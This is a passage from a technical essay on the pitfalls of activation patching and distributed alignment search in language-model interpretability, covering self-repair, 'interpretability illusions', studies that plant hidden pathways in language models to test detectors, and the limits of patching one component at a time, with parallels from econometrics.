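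Components can fit the same formula through different mechanisms. Head 10.7 responds by attending to a name and a neuron responds by reading a direction in the residual stream, but either can produce a roughly straight line. Normalisation remains a separate cause. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but they replaced one value with another, which need not shorten the residual stream. They accept that deletion does shorten it and that studies of deletion should control for this.

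They also don't rule out components that are inactive in the clean model and become active after an ablation. Their IOI experiment may have been poorly suited to finding such components because it replaced one name with another, so the Name Movers always wrote a name or a blend of two. A head that acts only when no name is written could have stayed inactive throughout.

The evidence best supports the view that much apparent self-repair is a graded response already present in normal operation, at least within the signal's natural range and on the two tasks tested. Premise 2 roughly holds for the components that respond this way, since they follow the same rule before and after a modest edit. The earlier view that self-repair has several causes still holds, because these components follow the rule in different ways.

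### Spillovers between workers and between heads

Even if later components respond normally, their response affects what an ablation measures. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference and a later component responds by subtracting 1. Removing the head lowers the logit difference by 2 if the later component is free to respond, and by 3 if the researcher freezes that component at its original output. The first figure is the head's total effect, and the second leaves out the later component's response. Both are valid, but researchers have to specify which one they want to measure.

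Economists call the corresponding problem interference between units. The potential outcomes Y1 and Y0 for a worker make sense only if the worker's earnings don't depend on who else attends the course. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in a French trial, published in 2013, of a programme that helped young graduates find jobs. They offered help to a larger share of jobseekers in some areas than in others, then compared people without the offer across areas. Participants gained partly because others looking for work in the same areas lost out. A simple comparison of participants with their neighbours would have counted the neighbours' losses as part of the programme's benefit.

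Heads interfere with one another in this way, but prompts don't, because the network processes each prompt separately. Freezing the other heads when one is ablated removes the interference, but it can also create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, with that head's output missing and the others unchanged.

Some responses to a policy appear only when it operates at scale. In 1998, James Heckman, Lance Lochner and Christopher Taber used a model of the American economy to study a college tuition subsidy. In the model, enrolment would rise substantially if wages stayed the same. But a national subsidy would produce many more graduates and lower the wage premium for a degree, which would discourage others from enrolling. After allowing for this, they estimated that enrolment would rise only about a tenth as much. A trial with a few hundred students could not have detected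 the difference, because it would have produced too few extra graduates to change wages.

Some components compensate for even a slight weakening of another component's signal. A researcher can estimate the strength of this compensation, γ, from a small edit and scale the response up within the natural range. Other components are backups that switch on only after another component fails, so small edits don't reveal them. Detecting them takes a large edit, which is also the kind most likely to push the network's activations outside their natural distribution.

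## Reaching the expected output by a route the model never uses

Self-repair can make a component look less important than it is. An edit can also make a component look more important than it is, by producing the output a hypothesis predicts through parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Premise 2 then fails, but the experiment appears to have succeeded. The risk is greatest when researchers search for an edit that produces the predicted output, as in distributed alignment search.

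### Distributed alignment search

Activation patching usually swaps whole neurons, heads or layers. But a network can spread one piece of information over many neurons and use the same neurons for several pieces. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find information stored this way.

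Their example is a small network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores the two inputs separately. Copying the stored first input from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should then change the answer to "true". Copying neuron h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". But the neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true".

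DAS learns the rotation:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations h and h′ at a chosen layer.
2. Rotate both with a matrix R.
3. Replace some coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate back and finish the base run.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights fixed, to bring the output closer to what the hypothesised algorithm would produce.

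When DAS swaps a single direction v of length 1, the edited activation is

ĥ = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of edits that produce the output the algorithm predicts. On a task that compares two pairs of objects, DAS reached 100%, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

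Step 5 rewards only the output. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the task. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A search over enough directions can therefore gain some control over the output even when the network has learned no algorithm.

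### A patch through a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a search could go wrong in a trained network. Their simplest example computes three hidden values from a number x and then outputs x again:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The value h₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output. The table shows the result of patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

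| What the researcher swaps | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The entire difference comes from h₁, but the patch writes half of it into h₂, where it affects the output. From the output alone, this direction appears to store x as well as h₃ does.

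A transformer's MLPs have many disconnected directions, along which changing the activations doesn't affect the MLP's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the Name Movers information about which of the two name positions to avoid. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction that makes the model choose the wrong name when they patch in its value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They measured how far the logit difference fell as a percentage of its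 clean value. A fall of more than 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No direction in the residual stream is completely disconnected. There, they removed the part that the Name Movers' queries can't read.)

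In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model. In the residual stream, all three patches work. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the result doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

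Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. A small change to one MLP's output weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the pattern helps to explain why earlier work found that such changes succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, these changes are nearly equivalent to an edit along one direction, and that edit stops working when its disconnected part is removed. A successful change to a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

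They expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They recommend searching the residual stream instead, because everything that passes between layers at a token position goes through it. They also recommend checking how later components use any direction found.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called their result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include all five developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that the geometry is common but regard it as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information.

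They argue that the test for an illusion also rejects genuine directions. In the three-value network, the direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

This figure depends on the length of the remainder, which the original code rescales to 1, as Wu and colleagues mention. Rescaling removes the loss, because the rescaled direction, (0, 0.89, 0.45), moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues say instead that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes the test too. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so the test can't separate genuine directions from misleading ones there. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 dimensions affect the output, so the test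 can give different results for different directions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little, since the difference halves when the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. But the model's average logit difference on the IOI task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with this effect would reliably change the answer.

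The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. DAS therefore only needed a direction that produced one particular answer, and that direction might not work for any other fact.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they obtained similar accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two groups mainly disagree about how to interpret these results. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates. They think this is unlikely because the same cancellation would have to occur in every MLP between two communicating components. They also acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the three-value network makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. Their argument therefore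 depends on treating MLPs and heads as meaningful units.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Both patches that make the three-value network output 5 create unnatural states. In natural runs, h₁ always equals h₃ and h₂ is always zero, but neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) meets both conditions. We therefore can't identify the misleading patch just by checking whether the state is off-distribution.

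Grant and colleagues instead ask how later computation responds to the displacement. Let ψ be that computation and X a set of natural states. They define the behavioural null-space as all displacements v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

A displacement in this set does not undermine claims about ψ's output. For example, (1, 0, 5) is the natural state (5, 0, 5) plus (−4, 0, 0), which does not change the output.

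But the misleading state (3, 2, 1) is also (5, 0, 5) plus (−2, 2, −4), a displacement that lies in the null-space because 2·2 − 4 = 0. Grant and colleagues say that a displacement can be harmless to a computation as a whole and still undermine claims about its internal steps. This one doesn't matter if a researcher claims only that the patch makes the network output 5, but it undermines the claim that the network normally stores x along the patched direction, because four-fifths of the output now comes through h₂, which is zero in every natural run.

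They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or causes a change in behaviour that the researcher's tests don't detect. In their example, four activations feed three units,

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

and the network answers "A" if their sum is positive. A researcher tries to turn class B into class A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

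| State | Activations | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds in both cases. In case 1 it works only through u₃, which is zero in every natural state. In case 2 it works through u₁, which is also active for some natural members of class A.

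An edit can also have side effects in contexts that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score depends on u₃ and on a number supplied by the context. In case 1, the edited network outputs "A" when this number is below 0.75 and "C" when it is higher. Without the edit, the network outputs "C" only when the number exceeds 1.25. A researcher whose test contexts all had numbers below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

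Grant and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify their claim before they can list which divergences are harmless. A researcher may even deliberately move a state within the supposed null-space to check that the output doesn't change.

### Training edits to stay near natural states

Since they had no general way to recognise pernicious divergence, Grant and colleagues tried to reduce all divergence. Their method adds a term to the DAS training loss. If an edit should give a variable a certain value, they collect natural activations in which the variable has that value and average them. With h_CL as this average, the extra term is

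½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL),

multiplied by an adjustable weight. It penalises edited states that are far from h_CL or point in a different direction.

They tried this loss on the 7-billion-parameter model from *Interpretability at Scale*. When the loss had a small weight, the edits kept their accuracy and the edited states moved closer to natural ones. A second version of the loss, which applies only to the swapped directions, cut the distance by more than three-quarters in their artificial classifier. It also improved transfer when they trained an alignment on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Over 30 training runs, distance from the natural states accounted for 73% of the variance in transfer accuracy. But the runs used three different losses, so other differences between the losses may explain part of this relationship.

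Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The average can also be a poor target. In the four-activation example, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are zero there, so the network wouldn't answer "A".

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway, so there is nothing to check a detector against. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen solved this problem by adding hidden pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

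Each planted unit measures the input to a later MLP along one direction u and computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the MLP's input. The threshold b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An edit that pushes u·x above b activates the unit, which then shifts the model's answer. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four kinds of pathway:

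- silent: new units that are inactive on all benchmark prompts
- hijack: the planted signal drives one existing neuron
- distributed: the signal drives 64 existing neurons
- in-range: the signal drives 128 existing neurons but never pushes any of them outside its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

The study covers 928 configurations, some without planted pathways, and 1,405,500 edits. For each edit in a model with planted pathways, Liu and Chen compared the results with the pathways switched on and off. They counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the expected answer only with the pathways on.

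### Distance from natural states as a warning

They then tested whether various detectors could identify the wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a random genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Two of the detectors measured how far the edited activation was from natural ones. One measured the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the other used local PCA to measure the distance to a flat surface fitted to neighbouring natural activations. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than guessing. On verb agreement, neither exceeded 0.62. Wrong-mechanism successes were therefore often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

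Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small push, while a genuine change often needs a larger one. Their design makes this likely, because the thresholds are only 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the highest natural value, and going one standard deviation past a threshold shifts the logit difference by about 3. Pathways that arise during training might need a much larger push. The result shows that a small push doesn't guarantee a genuine mechanism, but it doesn't show that the size of the push would be misleading in the same way in an ordinary model.

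Distance was better at identifying, among all edits, those in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the final margin. On this task, both measures scored between 0.65 and 0.84 for the silent, hijack and distributed pathways. Distance can therefore help flag risky edits in general, even though it fails to separate good successes from bad ones.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a different check, which isolates the part of an edited state that departs from nearby natural states, adds that part to other natural states, and tests whether the output changes. In a small synthetic network, this check rarely classified harmless divergence as pernicious. In the language models, its scores on successful edits ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

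### The clamping test

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the edit:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer.
2. For each MLP neuron in the later layers, record its range at the final token in each group, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
3. Run the edited model and note its answer.
4. Repeat the edited run, but clamp every later neuron to its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of earlier ones.
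5. Measure how much of the margin in favour of the answer disappears, and divide it by the median margin in natural runs.

If LD is the edited model's logit difference and LD_c is the logit difference after clamping, the score is

max(0, sign(LD)·(LD − LD_c)) / median |LD in natural runs|.

Suppose an edit makes the model prefer "she" to "he" by a margin of 3, and the median margin in natural runs is 4. In the edited run, a later neuron has an activation of 7, but it never exceeds 2 in natural runs that end in "she". If clamping the neuron to 2 changes the margin from 3 to −1, the score is the change of 4 divided by the median margin of 4, which is 1. A displacement that has no effect on later activations scores zero, however large it is.

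The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model for the silent, hijack and distributed pathways. This is partly by design, because clamping a silent unit to its natural range of zero switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They treat these three kinds of pathway as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test.

Clamping has almost nothing to correct when every neuron stays within its range. Liu and Chen therefore tried another version that first moves each layer's activations onto a flat surface fitted to the nearest natural activations, then clamps them. This version can correct an unusual combination of ordinary values. The table gives AUROC scores for in-range pathways.

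| Model | Gender, clamping only | Gender, with projection | Agreement, clamping only | Agreement, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps in most cases, but no detector reliably beat guessing on Qwen2.5-7B's gender task.

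### Optimised searches and planted pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained the pathways, then counted how many successes got more than half of their margin from those pathways. The ranges below cover the silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Model | Gender task | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
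| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Gradient descent often led to the planted route when that was the easier way to produce the required output. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low figures on verb agreement to the model's strong natural signal on that task. In-range pathways were also harder to exploit and accounted for 6–25% of successes on the gender task.

They also ran a restricted search that excluded the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most. If these directions contain the whole genuine signal, any success must come from other directions. On the gender task, the restricted search still succeeded on 8–26% of examples with the same three kinds of pathway, and these pathways dominated at least 76% of those successes.

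Economists use a similar check on the exclusion restriction. In 1990, Joshua Angrist estimated the effect of military service on earnings by comparing men with different numbers in the American draft lottery during the Vietnam War. The exclusion restriction here is that a man's number affected his earnings only through military service. It could fail if men with unlucky numbers stayed at college to avoid the draft and earned more as a result. Men born in 1953 also received numbers, but the draft ended before the army called them up. A link between their numbers and earnings would have revealed another route, but there was no significant one.

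The check works only if the restricted search excludes the known route completely. On verb agreement in the Pythia models, the planted pathways dominated only 20–51% of the search's successes, apparently because much of the genuine signal lay outside the excluded directions.

In GPT-2, Liu and Chen also added a penalty for activations that strayed from their natural patterns in the layers after the edit, which Grant and colleagues' loss does not cover. On the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of ordinary DAS successes that depended mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The restricted search also succeeded less often with the penalty, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still depended mainly on those pathways.

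### Evidence from unmodified models

Planted pathways can't show how often hidden pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to successful edits in unmodified models and counted how many scored above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For standard patching and DAS in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits scored above 1. In Pythia-6.9B, a restricted search that excluded only one principal direction and the ordinary DAS direction produced 2,232 successful edits, and none scored above 1.

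Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement (32%) scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. With four principal directions excluded, the figures were 47 of 155 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from edits at the final token, where unrestricted DAS produced only 2 in 808 successes. The restricted search succeeded in only 6% of attempts on verb agreement, so the 49 cases are about 2% of all attempts on that task.

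Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they have no pathway to switch off as a check. The neurons involved are active in natural runs, but the edits pushed them outside their usual range. Self-repair could also raise the scores, since clamping some neurons may change how later ones respond.

To find out what the test could miss, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to edits in the planted-pathway models that were known to succeed through the wrong mechanism. The test flagged 80–94% of those that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are therefore good evidence that standard edits on these tasks seldom rely on neurons outside their natural range, but almost no evidence about whether they rely on unusual combinations of ordinary values. If a fifth of all successful edits relied on in-range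 pathways like the planted ones, the test would flag only about 0.5% of successful edits, which is within the observed range. The test also examines only MLP neurons at the final token, so it doesn't cover routes through attention heads or other positions.

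## What removing one component at a time cannot identify

Suppose patching a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5. Researchers who assemble a circuit from such measurements usually assume that the head would still contribute 0.5 if something earlier in the network changed. This is premise 3, that an effect measured with everything else in place still holds when other components change. It failed in MambaVision, where removing a group of blocks together did several times the total damage of removing each one separately.

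Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which tests GPT-2 on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They picked three connections that form a chain: from the input to the first MLP, from there to attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Cutting any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or above, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who tested connections one at a time would call all three unnecessary. One cut already breaks the chain, so the damage from the second must involve other routes through the network. The 31% accuracy is also below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that replacing the connections' values with zeros added misleading information.

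### Reachable sets and blind spaces

Before reading any output, Kadu and colleagues can determine which explanations an experiment could tell apart. They describe each component's state by a number, so the state of two components is a point (a, b). The states that a design Q can produce, such as by patching one head at a time, form its reachable set, R_Q. A hypothesis is a function that predicts the output from the state. If two hypotheses agree at every state in R_Q, the experiment can't distinguish them.

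Functions that agree on the reachable set can differ in any way outside it, so the researcher has to specify a class F of candidates, such as all polynomials up to some degree. The blind space is then

N(Q, F) = {h in F : h(z) = 0 for every z in R_Q}.

Adding a member of the blind space to a hypothesis changes none of its predictions for the experiment.

In econometric terms, the reachable set is the support of the experimental data. If the blind space contains anything besides zero, the data don't identify the hypothesis within its class. For example, natural runs of the earlier network reach only the line b = 2a, so among linear formulas the blind space consists of the multiples of b − 2a. Adding b − 2a to 3a gives a + b, and adding 1.5(b − 2a) to 3a gives 1.5b, so natural runs couldn't separate the three formulas.

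Like King and Zeng's hull test, this check needs no outcome data. A second experiment can shrink the blind space but never enlarge it, because a term stays undetected only if it is zero at every state tested in either experiment.

### Two components, patched separately

Suppose component B copies the value of an earlier component A, so b = a, and both values are zero in the clean run. Patching A and letting B recompute moves the state along the line b = a. Patching only B leaves A at its clean value, so the state moves along the line a = 0. The product a(b − a) is zero on both lines, so we can add any multiple of it to a hypothesis without changing its predictions for patches to one component (single-site predictions). The table compares three such hypotheses.

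| Experiment | State (a, b) | a + b | a + b + a(b − a) | a + b − 3a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1, B recomputes | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 1, hold B at 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 3 | (1, 3) | 4 | 6 | −2 |

At the joint state (1, 3), the product a(b − a) equals 2, and the hypotheses predict different outputs. Moving B from 0 to 3 adds 3 to the output under every hypothesis when A is clean, but with A at 1 the same move changes the output by 3, 6 or −6, depending on the hypothesis. Single patches therefore don't determine even the sign of B's effect once A has changed.

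The joint patch would answer the question, but it puts the network in another state that natural inputs never produce, because B no longer copies A.

### How much can stay hidden

The same construction works for any affine connection b = ma + c. If a₀ is A's clean value, every polynomial that is zero at all the single-site states is a multiple of

(a − a₀)(b − ma − c).

A cubic polynomial in a and b has ten coefficients. The blind cubics are this product multiplied by any linear combination of 1, a and b, so they take up three of the ten dimensions.

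With k components, the cubic class has (k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)/6 dimensions. Patching each component separately gives k lines of states. A cubic restricted to a line has four coefficients, but all the lines pass through the clean state, so together they give only 3k + 1 independent constraints. For five components, that is 16 constraints on 56 dimensions, which leaves 40 dimensions (71.4%) undetermined. Patching all five together, in every combination of four values each, would identify every cubic but would take 4⁵ = 1,024 runs.

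Fewer terms can stay hidden when connections are curved. Kadu and colleagues prove that with an idealised normalisation step between A and B, no term below degree five can stay hidden, because the states lie on a curve whose simplest polynomial equation has degree four, and the factor (a − a₀) adds one more degree. With a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, the curve satisfies no polynomial equation, so no polynomial term can stay hidden.

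These shares count dimensions in a chosen class of formulas, so they don't give the probability that a real network contains a hidden interaction. The proofs also assume that the researcher can test every point along each line or curve, but any finite set of runs leaves some high-degree polynomial undetected.

### Weak evidence in trained models

In a trained model, B's recomputed values scatter around any fitted line. If b is 1.1 when a is 1, the product a(b − a) is 0.1 instead of zero, so a single patch gives a little information about the product. The product is still 2 when a is 1 and b is 3.

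Kadu and colleagues measured this difference in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each using a pair of attention layers. They summarised each layer's output by how far it pushed the model towards one of the task's two answers. For every run, they estimated the blind term from the internal states alone, then calculated the term's mean square on separate states produced by single and joint patches. No cubic term was exactly invisible to single patches, but in 171 runs the blind term's mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patches than under single ones. In 180 runs, this increase was greater than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

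A fair comparison of single and joint patching needs edits of the same strength in both. At first, only the single patches pushed activations beyond their values on the donor prompts, where polynomials can grow quickly. With that mismatch, joint patching appeared to measure at least one term less well than single patching in 105 runs. After the researchers matched the ranges, this happened in nine runs.

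Economists call the resulting problem weak identification, one of more than two dozen terms for identification that Lewbel (2018) surveys in *The Identification Zoo*. *A Generalized Argmax Theorem* (2022) defines a parameter as weakly identified if the function a researcher maximises to estimate it is flat, or nearly flat, around the maximum. Many values of the parameter then fit almost equally well.

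The standard case involves an instrument, which shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. Angrist assumed this of draft lottery numbers. The estimated effect of military service on earnings is the difference in earnings between men with unlucky and lucky numbers, divided by the difference in the share who served. If an unlucky number raises that share by 20 percentage points, a $5 error in the earnings difference becomes a $25 error in the estimate. If it raises the share by one point, the error becomes $500. Weak overlap also involves dividing by small numbers, but they are small because some group rarely receives the treatment.

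Andrews, Stock and Sun (2018) explain in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression* that conventional estimates and tests become unreliable when instruments are weak. The usual confidence interval is unreliable too. *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification* (2026) cites a 1997 result by Jean-Marie Dufour that any interval guaranteed to have finite length has a confidence level of zero under weak identification. A valid method must therefore sometimes report that the data do not rule out any value.

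For eight combinations of model and task, Kadu and colleagues calculated how precisely single and joint patches would estimate the interaction coefficients. Single patches typically gave standard errors 4 to 833 times as large as joint patches did, depending on the combination. The researchers chose the analysis of the 185 runs after inspecting the data, and the runs share prompts and tasks, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is in general. These results don't establish that the interaction exists, only that single patches would be a poor way to find it.

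### The four-point contrast

The four-point contrast, T(u, v), measures the interaction between A and B directly. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the researcher sets A's output to u and B's to v, with 0 standing for a clean output. Moving B from its clean output to v changes the logit difference by Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) when A is set to u, and by Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0) when A is clean. T(u, v) is the first change minus the second, the same arithmetic as difference-in-differences in economics. For the three hypotheses in the table, T(1, 3) is 0, 3 and −9, respectively. Ordinary patching of A supplies neither Y(u, v) nor Y(u, 0), because B recomputes its output, so each contrast takes two extra runs.

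Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. They tried twelve pairs of heads on three prompts and kept 31 of the 36 cases, with 256 joint states for each. In the median case, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over the states). The largest single contrast within a case was typically 17.4% of the effect's typical size, and the largest across all cases was about 0.30 logits.

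A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. For every template, the median contrast was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. The second criterion is looser than it sounds, because 1% of that range was about 6.5% of the typical effect in the original data.

The replication also compared these pairs with control pairs, in which an early head with no known role in the task replaced the S-Inhibition head. This comparison was inconclusive because most of the control contrasts were too close to the numerical noise of the computation. Only 111 of 268 were more than ten times as large as the noise. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, since the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

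Premise 3 therefore held fairly well for these pairs, but under a restrictive condition. S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, and hence what they write. The experiment removes that influence by setting the Name Mover's output directly. It tests only whether later layers combine the two outputs additively, and additivity is plausible for heads that write into the same running total near the end of the network.

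### A failed extrapolation from single patches

Kadu and colleagues also tried to avoid the extra runs by fitting a cubic polynomial to the single-site data and using it to predict the joint states. The cubic's median R² on joint states was −439, which means its squared errors were about 440 times as large as those from always guessing the average. A simpler model with no interaction terms reached 0.70.

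The interaction terms caused the failure. Single patches barely constrained their coefficients, and at the joint states the terms were no longer small, so errors in the coefficients produced large errors in the output. When the cubic predicted the four-point contrast, its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time. King and Zeng's line and curve diverged in the same way outside the survey data, but here the researchers could run the missing cases and measure the model's error.

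The cubic's nominal 95% limits contained the measured contrasts at all 256 joint states in only 12 of the 31 cases. Conventional significance tests on the single-site data seemed to detect an interaction in 26 of the 31 circuit pairs and none of the 28 control pairs. But when the standard errors were calculated in five other ways, the tests also seemed to detect an interaction in 8 to 16 of the control pairs.

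### Total and controlled direct effects

Patching A measures A's total effect only if B is free to respond. If the researcher holds B fixed, patching A measures its controlled direct effect.

Suppose a training course raises earnings by teaching new skills and also leads some workers to move to a city. The total effect includes the gains from moving. A controlled direct effect compares earnings with and without the course while holding everyone's location fixed, so it can depend on which location is chosen. If the skills are worth $90 a week in the city and $30 elsewhere, the controlled direct effect is $90 when everyone is kept in the city and $30 when everyone is kept elsewhere.

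In the two-component table, the total effect of setting A to 1 is 2 under every hypothesis. With B held at 0, the direct effect is 1, 0 or 4. With B held at 3, it is 1, 3 or −5. Only the purely additive hypothesis gives the same direct effect at both values of B, so a paper that reports a direct effect needs to state the values at which it held the other components.

Holding B at its clean value and letting it recompute miss different terms, so neither simply gives stronger evidence. Patching A with B held at 0, and then patching B alone, reaches the lines b = 0 and a = 0. The term ab is zero on both lines, so this design misses it but detects a(b − a). Letting B recompute replaces the line b = 0 with b = a, so that design detects ab but misses a(b − a). Each design leaves three of the ten dimensions of cubic polynomials in a and b undetermined. Using both leaves one, the multiples of ab(b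 − a), which is zero on all three lines but equals 6 at (1, 3).

### Interactions inside ordinary patching scores

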